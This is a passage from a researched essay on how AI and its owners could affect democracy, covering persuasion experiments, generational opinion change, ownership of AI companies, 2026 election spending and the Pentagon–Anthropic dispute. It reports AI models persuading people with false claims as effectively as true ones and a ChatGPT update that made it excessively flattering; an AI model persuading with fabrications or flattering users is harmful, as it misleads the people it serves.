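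Elite norms are therefore a source of delay, and the one that depends least on mass cooperation. They would probably weaken if nobody were punished for breaking them, and Graham and Svolik's results suggest that voters already punish violations only lightly. AI owners may also feel less bound by such norms than presidents do, because they hold no public office with its own customs.

### Could AI manufacture consent?

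A ruler or owner who still needed public approval might try to produce it with AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

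The human experts had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and researched them in advance. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
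| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the experimenters limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People were also very poor at telling when their partner had made things up.

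In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to a charity. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect, and neither the models nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations. The participants had agreed to take part in paid online studies, and their persuaders were strangers. Changing people's opinion of a policy is also probably easier than changing their opinion of who should govern.

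One conversation would therefore not produce lasting consent. Repeated conversations might, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, but nobody has yet tested whether repetition sustains the effect. Competition between persuaders could cancel out some of the effect, unless a few companies decided which positions to promote through their models. Owners would have the most reason to manufacture consent while votes still counted, and little reason once they no longer needed it.

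Citizens could also use AI to defend themselves. Page argues that it could let them quickly check politicians' claims and compare them with past statements, which would give politicians a reason to be more careful. He cites an experiment with around 3,000 participants in which researching political questions with AI improved people's knowledge and their ability to recognise false information. Ordinary internet searches helped about as much, so AI's advantage may be mostly convenience. Activists in Brazil have used software called Rosie since 2016 to identify suspicious expense claims by members of parliament.

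Page adds that this depends on AI systems serving their users, with little central influence from the companies that make them. Better information also helps only if people act on it. *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?* (2025) argues that voters must not only disapprove of undemocratic conduct but also withdraw their support at the next election. Graham and Svolik's respondents recognised undemocratic positions and often still voted for candidates who held them.

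In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults published in April 2025, about six in ten had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. A similar share worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. In a Gallup survey the same year, about four in five wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. None of these questions covered the companies' political power, or whether people would vote against their own party to limit it.

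## Cohort studies and the pace of generational turnover

Many adults keep the political views they formed when young, so public opinion changes partly because older people die and younger people reach voting age. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, a cohort being the people born in a given period. Because the process is slow, democratic habits could survive for a while after an economy stopped needing workers. How long they lasted would depend on how often adults change their minds, and on whether the people with those habits still have votes and offices that influence government decisions.

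### Splitting a change in opinion

In 1989, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published a simple way to separate replacement from individual change. It uses surveys that ask the same question over many years, and needs only each person's birth year and the year of the interview. A regression estimates how much opinion differs between people born a year apart, and how much it changes each year among people born at the same time. Then:

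individual change = yearly change among people born at the same time × length of the period

replacement = difference per birth year × rise in the average birth year

Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for a policy rose from 30 to 50 per cent between 1990 and 2020, while the average birth year of the people surveyed rose from 1945 to 1970. If support is 0.4 percentage points higher for each later birth year, generational replacement accounts for 0.4 × 25 = 10 points of the rise. If support within each birth cohort also rose by a third of a point a year, individual change accounts for the other 10.

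Kranjac and Wagmiller's *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (2021) applied this method to one of the largest shifts in American opinion. The share of adults who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. Individual change accounted for 27.2 percentage points of the rise and cohort replacement for 17.4. The remaining 2 points or so arise because the method fits straight lines to a curved trend.

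| Period | Individual change (points) | Per year | Replacement (points) | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | −0.3 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| 1991–2002 | 9.6 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| 2002–2018 | 21.0 | 1.3 | 8.2 | 0.5 |

Replacement never contributed much more than half a point a year, even on an issue that divided the generations sharply. Until 1991 it had little visible effect, because people already in the electorate were becoming less accepting while more accepting newcomers joined. Support for elections may be steady for a similar reason, with adults who have come to care more about them offsetting newcomers who care less.

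The method can't fully separate the effects of birth year from those of age, because a person's birth year and the survey date determine their age. The estimated contribution of cohort replacement also includes differences in upbringing and circumstances. When Kranjac and Wagmiller allowed for changes in education, religious attendance, political views and several other characteristics, the estimate for the whole period fell by 46 per cent.

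### How settled adult views are

Comparing cohorts can't show whether any particular person has changed their mind. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) examined 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour in American surveys from 2006 to 2014 that questioned the same adults three times, about two years apart.

Their test relies on the difference between changing one's mind and wavering. If people have changed their minds for good, their second answer should predict their third better than their first answer does. If they were only wavering, the first two answers should be equally useful. The prediction is:

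third answer = α + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

Here α is a constant and β measures how consistent people's answers are. The important number is φ, the weight on the second answer. It is 0.5 if people always return to a settled view and moves towards 1 as more of the changes in their answers last.

One question was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If they had all been wavering, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change.

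About 40 per cent of the measures showed no sign of lasting change. On most measures, less than 1 per cent of people seemed to change for good over two years, and the share did not exceed 5 per cent on any measure. On some questions, including general political outlook, all the evidence of lasting change came from people aged 30 or under. Gay rights were an exception, with signs of lasting change on all six questions.

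Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same surveys with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. Of 536 tests, 71 per cent favoured settled views, 16 per cent favoured lasting change, and the rest were inconclusive. The earlier result is therefore less likely to have come from the choice of statistics, but the reanalysis is not independent evidence because it used the same people and questions.

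The sociologist Philipp Lersch also objects, in *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), that four years is a short time to watch someone. His study uses six long-running surveys. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024) summarises his findings as showing that adults do change, but by little compared with the lasting differences between people. The two results are compatible. If a different 1 per cent of people changed their minds for good every two years, a fifth of the population would have changed after forty years but only about one in forty after five.

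Older people also change their views. Danigelis (2007) found that Americans over 60 often changed more than those under 40, mostly towards greater tolerance. *Ten-year panel data confirm generation gap but climate beliefs increase* found that belief in climate change, and in human responsibility for it, rose at similar rates among younger and older adults between 2009 and 2018. Kiley and Vaisey's test would largely miss such a shift, because it can't detect a change that moves everyone equally in the same direction.

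Adults therefore seem to keep most of their views most of the time but reconsider some when an issue is prominent in public life. Vaisey and Kiley suspect that lasting change happens mainly around major public events. The loss of most jobs to AI would surely be one, so people would probably hold their views less firmly during such a transition than evidence from ordinary years suggests.

How opinion changes may also depend on the topic. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey compared opinions on 56 topics in eight countries between 1981 and 2020, and found that opinions on topics people find hard to discuss changed more through generational replacement. If criticising AI owners became risky, views about them might also become harder to change through conversation.

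### Five years or forty

The American electorate numbers roughly 245 million. Each year about 4 million Americans turn 18, adding about 1.6 per cent, and about 3 million die, removing about 1.2 per cent. A rough calculation can put annual turnover at 1.5 per cent. Young people vote less than older people, so turnover among actual voters is slower at first.

Suppose that 70 per cent of people leaving the electorate would make some personal sacrifice to defend elections, but only 50 per cent of newcomers would, and that nobody changes their mind. The table shows how far total support would fall.

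| Length of transition | Replaced at 1.5% a year | Fall in support | Replaced at 2% a year | Fall in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.5% | 1.5 points | 10% | 2 points |
| 40 years | 60% | 12 points | 80% | 16 points |

The fall during a five-year transition would probably be even smaller. Somebody who turned 18 at the end of it would have been 13 when it began, and would have grown up largely in the old economy.

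After a fast transition, almost everyone who had learned to expect elections would still be alive, and most judges, officers and officials would still be serving. If officials served for 30 years on average, about a sixth would retire within five years. After forty years, hardly any officials from the time when the economy needed workers would remain, and most voters would have grown up since the transition began. A slow transition therefore gives citizens more time to respond but weakens the habits they might rely on to do so.

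New habits of resistance also take time to form. British workers had to learn how to run unions, pay strikers and keep a party together. Industry employed more people than farming by 1801, but the Trades Union Congress first met only in 1868, and the Labour Party won its first majority in 1945. Laws against unions and limits on the vote caused much of this delay, so it does not measure how slowly people learn. But citizens facing a five-year transition would mostly have to use the organisations they already had, many of which, such as unions, rely on the power to strike.

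If individuals change their minds, they could abandon elections sooner than generational replacement alone would suggest, but they could also learn sooner to oppose AI owners. Through replacement alone, support for elections would take about 33 years to fall from 60 to 50 per cent, assuming a 20-point gap between people leaving the population and those entering it. At the rate at which individual Americans changed their minds about same-sex relations after 2002, the same fall would take less than eight years.

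### When a leading figure dies

The death of one unusually influential person can have a large effect. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested the physicist Max Planck's claim that new scientific truths succeed because their opponents eventually die. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61, and compared these scientists' subfields with similar ones whose leading figures were still alive.

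After the scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the field than the comparison would predict, while non-collaborators published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years, this increase had offset the collaborators' decline. Much of the new work came from people who had previously worked in other fields. The increase was largest for influential research, with non-collaborators producing about 38 per cent more papers that ended up among the most cited 1 per cent.

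The prospect of challenging a famous scientist seems to have discouraged outsiders more than anything the scientist did through grants or journals. However, fewer outsiders entered the field when the scientist's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their results even to other sciences, whose research teams may work quite differently.

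When a ruler dies, the people left behind often control the army and the treasury. *When Dictators Die* (2016), by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. The regime survived in 92 per cent of cases.

Death still prevents rulers from controlling what their successors do. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him as Spain's head of state, expecting him to preserve the regime. Franco died in 1975, and Spain held free elections in 1977 with the new king's support. Citizens who have lost most of their leverage might still benefit when a successor departs from the previous ruler's plans, though they could not count on it.

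### Control that can outlast a founder

Company founders can keep control for as long as they live, and can sometimes decide who has it afterwards. In 2025, for example, Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, had about 2.2 billion Class A shares with one vote each and about 340 million Class B shares with ten votes each. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, held nearly all the Class B shares. These made up about 13 per cent of the company's shares but carried 61 per cent of the votes, so the other shareholders could not outvote him even if they all agreed.

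Facebook warned in the prospectus for its 2012 initial public offering that if Mark Zuckerberg still controlled the company when he died, control might pass to a person or entity he had chosen. That entity could be a trust, which holds property under its founder's written instructions. English common law traditionally required most private trusts to end within 21 years of the death of someone alive when they began. South Dakota abolished its limit in 1983, and Florida now allows trusts to last up to 1,000 years.

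A founder's control can still end or weaken. Shares with extra votes usually lose them when the holder sells, and some companies end the extra votes after a fixed number of years or when the founder dies. Trustees also grow old, and may interpret their instructions differently from the founder. If AI systems managed a trust's assets or voted its shares, the interpretation of the founder's instructions might change less from one generation to the next, but a court or legislature could still intervene as long as it remained independent of the owners.

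### Staff replaced by an update

A ruler who distrusts the civil service can dismiss people quickly, but recruiting and training replacements takes years. If AI systems did the same work, a single update could change how all of them behaved. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT, then used by about 500 million people a week, excessively flattering. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. This was an accident in a consumer product, but it illustrates how quickly an AI system's owner can spread a change and reverse it.

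Copies of one model are also much less independent of one another than human officials are. If an unlawful order needs many officials, at least one is likely to refuse because each decides separately, but 100 copies of a model that all respond the same way are no more likely to refuse than one copy. A model trained to reject unlawful orders could make refusal far more reliable than it is among people, but only until somebody with access retrained it.

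A government could instead leave its AI systems unchanged. A model trained in 2030 could still apply the rules and assumptions of that year in 2070, when nearly all human officials from 2030 would have retired. This might preserve democratic procedures for longer than human officials would, or preserve a dictator's policies after the dictator's death.

AI could make the turnover of officials almost instantaneous or stop it, depending on who controlled the updates. A legislature could restore some of the delay by requiring a court and an independent agency to approve important updates, or by using models from rival companies for different tasks. These safeguards would depend on people who could refuse to approve a change without losing their jobs.

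## Ownership data and rivalry among AI owners

Using models from rival companies protects a government only if the companies are really independent of one another. Division among elites also depends on real differences between the owners, and it helps citizens only if the citizens have something to offer.

### Shares and votes

The people who make the decisions at the leading American AI companies often own only a small part of the shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026. Amazon owns 14.7 per cent of the company and Google owns 13.7 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, but their shares carry no votes.

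Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a company set up for the seven founders holds one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so if a simple majority is enough, four people can outvote every other shareholder. Counting their ordinary shares, the founders have about 61 per cent of the votes and roughly 13 per cent of the company, which is very close to Zuckerberg's position at Meta. Unlike him, they do not choose most of the board. A trust does, and Financial Express reports that it is meant to have five independent trustees.

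At OpenAI, control and ownership are even further apart. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 per cent after the company's restructuring in October 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the foundation appoints the company's entire board. Microsoft's stake had fallen from about 27 per cent to 24 per cent by September 2026, Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports, and the Japanese investor SoftBank had about 13 per cent, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, owned no shares in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026), but he is one of the foundation's eight directors.

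Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. Together with Zuckerberg, Anthropic's founders and trustees, and the OpenAI Foundation's directors, they make up the roughly two dozen people who have the final say over five of the leading companies.

### Computing power and shared investors

Control of a company is worth less if somebody else owns the computers it runs on. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, examined 500 large AI computing systems. Companies' share of these systems' computing power rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell. About three quarters of the computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. These shares are approximate because the data covered perhaps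 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total.

Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from companies that invest in them. OpenAI promised in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. A supplier of that size could do an AI company a lot of damage by withdrawing, but it would also lose a big customer. Infobae reports that OpenAI accounted for almost 11 per cent of Microsoft's sales in the quarter ending in September 2026.

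Some investors also own parts of several rivals, which gives them less reason to want one to ruin another. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, also committed up to $50 billion to OpenAI, with $35 billion of that dependent on future conditions, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it.

Economists disagree about how much overlapping ownership matters. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) estimated that overlapping shareholders had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 per cent on the average route, but Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) reanalysed the airline data and found no such effect. Amazon's lack of votes at Anthropic also limits its influence as a shareholder, though it may have more as a supplier.

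### What households own

Ordinary people could buy shares in Anthropic's listing, but only a small part of the company. Up to 20 per cent of the shares on offer were for individual investors, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?* puts the main offering at 980 million shares, so individuals could buy at most 196 million of them, fewer than any one of the founders kept. OpenAI raised about $3 billion from individuals in early 2026, worth roughly a third of 1 per cent of the company.

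Many more people will own AI companies through retirement accounts and index funds, which buy shares across the stock market. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, 58 per cent of American families owned shares in some form, but the richest tenth of households hold nearly nine tenths of the value of shares and funds outside workplace pensions. Fund managers usually cast the votes attached to fund-held shares. Natalia Renta, of the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, argues that recent changes in state company law have made it harder for pension funds and other shareholders to hold insiders to account. She says venture capital firms, Musk and Zuckerberg were among those who pushed for the changes.

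New shareholders might have some influence if a company kept needing their money. Anthropic is unprofitable, but Mint reports that the listing left it with about $250 billion to spend, so management had little immediate reason to respond when its shares fell below the issue price within days. OpenAI is more exposed to investor pressure. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports, citing investors, that the company raised $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion after seeking $1.5 trillion. This gives investors such as SoftBank leverage that most citizens don't have.

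Owning a few shares may still change how people vote. Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave voters small amounts of financial assets, or money to buy them. This raised the vote for parties that favoured a peace settlement by 4 to 6 percentage points (*Valuing Peace*, 2019). If AI shares had a similar effect, small shareholders might become more interested in AI policy. They might also oppose taxes on AI profits, even if the taxes would benefit them more than their shares.

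### How often the lead changes

Rivalry over model quality is strong. One early measure is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for almost a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. Models from Google and xAI also reached first place within the following year, and OpenAI regained it more than once.

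Such rankings depend on what they measure, and Arena voters may reward a pleasant style. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. The turnover was also within a small group, so a government or a citizen could switch suppliers every few months and still depend on the same few owners.

Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, reduce that dependence. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them had trailed the most advanced models by about three months on average. A delay that short would make it hard for one owner to keep a capability from everybody else for long. But the people who benefit most from a free model are those with enough computers to run millions of copies. If AI decided economic and military contests, an owner with a hundred times as many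 chips as an opponent would have a large advantage even if both had the same model.

### Why divided elites have shared power

Acemoglu and Robinson explain the extension of the vote as a concession to people who might revolt. Other scholars argue that some of the elite wanted a wider electorate for their own reasons. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that a larger electorate forces candidates to offer things that benefit everybody instead of winning by handing out favours.

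In a simplified version of their model, 100 people have the vote and each pays £1 in tax. A candidate can spend the £100 on a sewer worth £1.50 to everyone in town, or divide it among 51 voters, who get £1.96 each. Those 51 prefer the cash, so the candidate who offers it wins. If another 300 people who pay no tax get the vote, a majority is 201 and the £100 comes to only about 50p each, so the candidate who offers the sewer wins.

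The original voters gain from this. Before the reform, a voter who did not know who would receive the cash could expect £1 on average. After it, everyone gets £1.50. The example assumes that taxes stay the same. If the new voters could raise them a lot, the original voters might no longer support the reform. Lizzeri and Persico's main evidence is from nineteenth-century Britain, where spending on public health and other local services grew as the electorate expanded.

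Ben Ansell and David Samuels give a different reason in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014). They argue that a new economic elite with no political power fears the government more than it fears poor voters, so it demands a parliament that can stop the people who run the state from seizing its wealth. Using data from as far back as 1820, they found that democracy was more likely to emerge where incomes were unequal and less likely where land ownership was unequal. They interpret income inequality as a sign of a rising industrial class.

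Such an elite needed mass support to win the British reform of 1832. Thomas Attwood, a banker, led a mass movement in Birmingham that demanded reform. When the House of Lords obstructed the bill in May, reformers held huge meetings and urged people to withdraw their gold from the banks. Manufacturers and bankers could not have applied that much pressure by themselves. Yet the reform added so few voters that most of the workers who had joined in still could not vote.

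Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, also thinks popular anger achieves little without leaders from the elite. He expects AI to produce such leaders by taking work from highly educated people, and he worries most about lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010, and he cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work. A reader of his essay objected that the country has neither a large young generation nor a revolutionary programme. Turchin accepted the point about age but considered it minor.

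His comparison with horses suggests a bigger difficulty. The number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960 without political consequences, because horses had no power. Unemployed lawyers could organise a movement, but their followers' strikes and protests would have lost much of their force.

### Would AI owners need allies?

Like the rising elites Ansell and Samuels describe, AI owners have a great deal of wealth that a government might want to seize. But they already have the vote and easy access to politicians, which those elites lacked. They would probably ask for protection from the state rather than for more voters. Popular support would add little if a dispute were decided by who had more money, chips or autonomous weapons.

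Lizzeri and Persico's argument depends less on anybody's labour. An AI company that expected the government to give every contract to a rival might prefer a large electorate, because politicians would then lose more votes by favouring one company. This could be true even if no voter had a job. But the argument holds only while elections decide how the state spends its money, and the companies could agree to divide the contracts instead of supporting a larger electorate. They could also provide for themselves many of the services that Victorian elites needed from the state.

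Rival owners might still want independent courts and limits on government, because none of them could be sure of being in favour. But like Weingast's barons, they would mainly defend the rules that protected themselves. If Renta is right, some of the most powerful owners in her example used their influence to weaken the rights of smaller ones.

In *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato doubts that AI owners support even the courts. He argues that AI companies and populist politicians both regard regulators and independent courts as obstacles, though for different reasons. His evidence is a general pattern of political proposals, and he does not show that AI owners as a group support them. A company can also want a court to enforce its contracts but object when the same court enforces a safety law. Rivalry among AI owners may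 therefore preserve commercial law for longer than it preserves public control over companies.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Another reply is that votes remain worth winning as long as elections decide who makes the rules. The American elections of 2026 support this reply. Two networks of political groups, both with money from the AI industry, together spent more than $115 million. Most of it went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published before all the results were known.

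| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that replace state laws | Stricter rules, with states free to pass their own |
| Prominent backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence. The networks fought directly over a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, was a candidate. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups favouring regulation spent $19 million to help Bores, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost by 35 per cent to 39 to Micah Lasher,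 who had support from neither network, although the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores and told both companies that he would not take his cues from them.

Other spending had equally awkward results. Leading the Future's Republican arm helped pay for a $4.8 million effort to elect Darline Graham to the Senate in South Carolina, but she lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). In Florida, the network spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then endorsed state AI rules. In a Montana primary, by contrast, Al Olszewski lost by 30 points after a group with funding from Brockman spent $877,000 on his opponent. "I got crushed," he told the Los Angeles Times (*'I got crushed'*, 2026). We cannot tell from these cases how many votes the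 money changed.

The networks' appeals to voters were limited. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to advertise on subjects such as the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI. The other side did much the same, with one advertisement praising a Utah Republican by quoting Donald Trump. About three quarters of the spending went to primaries, where fewer people vote, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The Intercept found that only 5 per cent of the two largest networks' direct spending went to contested general elections, according to HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

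Meanwhile, voters were becoming more hostile to AI. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. A survey for CNBC found that 52 per cent favoured pausing advanced AI until Congress passed rules, while 32 per cent were against. But AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in another poll that Rogelberg cites, so many candidates could ignore it. Graham and Svolik's results suggest that people who disliked AI would often still vote for their own party.

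Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which need land, electricity and local permission. Such votes give citizens leverage that does not depend on having a job, and it could last after full automation if owners still had to build where local votes counted. The leverage is weaker if a company can move to a town with fewer restrictions.

OpenAI's employees had the more familiar leverage of workers whose skills a company needs. After the Bores race, many of them protested against Brockman's political spending, and he cancelled a planned $25 million donation. A company that needed fewer skilled people could ignore such a protest more easily.

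AI owners could also afford to spend far more than they have so far. The two networks together spent less than 0.05 per cent of the $250 billion that Anthropic reportedly has. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite spends more when it has more to lose, and this election was mainly about safety rules and whether states may write them. An election about taking a large share of AI profits might attract far more money and unite donors who were opponents in 2026.

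Owners who oppose new rules also have an easier task than owners who want them. A federal bill needs both houses of Congress and usually 60 of the 100 senators, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. A network that loses most of its important races can still block a bill by helping to elect 41 senators who oppose it. If automation is weakening existing laws, blocking new ones is enough to let drift continue.

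### Where the rivals agree

Competing AI companies have cooperated openly for years. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. That July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to work together on safety.

In September 2026, Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the industry's rate of progress and seek global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, while Musk wrote "Dario is right". Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

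AI owners disagree about regulation and compete for customers, but several of them want to coordinate on the pace of development. Their proposals were public and are not evidence of a secret plan against citizens. Still, companies that can agree on how fast to advance might also be able to agree on how much tax to accept. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back output, partly because such agreements protect them from newcomers. A joint slowdown could give legislatures time to act, but it could also help the current leaders stay ahead.

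The need for computing power gives AI companies another shared interest. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, argues that this need has concentrated capital and increased investment in fixed assets. This has made the industry more interested in regulatory capture, or control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. A data centre is expensive and cannot move, so its owner has a lot to lose from a hostile law. In Garfinkel's terms, that makes the owner more like a landowner than a factory owner.

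In *The Market Power of Technology* (2023), the economist Mordecai Kurz gives a broader explanation for the concentration of wealth. He argues that innovation gives a company market power, which it then extends by improving its technology and buying potential competitors. He says competition alone does not remove this power, so governments have to limit it through taxes and antitrust law, and their failure to do so since the 1980s has increased inequality and endangered democracy. The frequent changes of leader in AI are a problem for this theory if it is about single companies, but less so if the lead passes among a few companies and no others can afford to join them.

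Government action can also make concentration worse. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the leading companies for help, and that those companies often end up writing the rules. Google might easily afford a safety test, for instance, that a new company could not. This is a good reason to look closely at who drafts a rule, but having no rules would not necessarily spread ownership more widely, because the cost of computing power would still keep most newcomers out.

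## Case reports of governments, armed force and AI owners

AI companies may help write the rules, but they do not command police or soldiers. A government that commands them can in principle overrule any owner, however rich, though citizens won't necessarily benefit.

### Two owners who lost

In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia. He controlled the oil company Yukos and gave money to opposition parties. Police arrested him that October, and the government presented Yukos with tax demands that eventually exceeded $20 billion. In December 2004 it auctioned the company's main production unit for about $9.3 billion to a previously unknown firm. The state oil company Rosneft bought that firm within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. A tribunal in The Hague awarded the former majority shareholders $50 billion in 2014, and Russia refused to pay.

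The Chinese payments company Ant Group planned to raise about $34 billion in November 2020, in what would have been the largest stock market listing ever. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. The authorities summoned him on 2 November and halted the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to start. Ma gave up control of the company in January 2023, and Ant paid a fine of about $1 billion that July.

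Neither man had any force to resist the state, and neither state needed him personally. The oil wells and the payment network kept working under other management. Chinese borrowers may have gained a little, since Ant had arranged huge numbers of loans but kept very few on its own books. But the public in both countries gained no say over the government. Russia abolished direct elections for regional governors in the same month as the Yukos auction.

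### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States has independent courts, which makes its dispute with Anthropic a better test. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not regard these terms as a security risk at the time and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance.

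In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its internal AI platform and asked Anthropic for permission to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

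Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. His department formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei emailed him new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close".

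Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The table lists the measures that the government threatened or took.

| Measure | What it would do | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions | Hegseth never used it |
| Trump's order | End all federal use of Anthropic's products | California court ruled it unlawful |
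| Hegseth's contractor ban | Stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all | California court ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Exclude Anthropic from national security systems because an "adversary" might sabotage them | California court ruled it unlawful |
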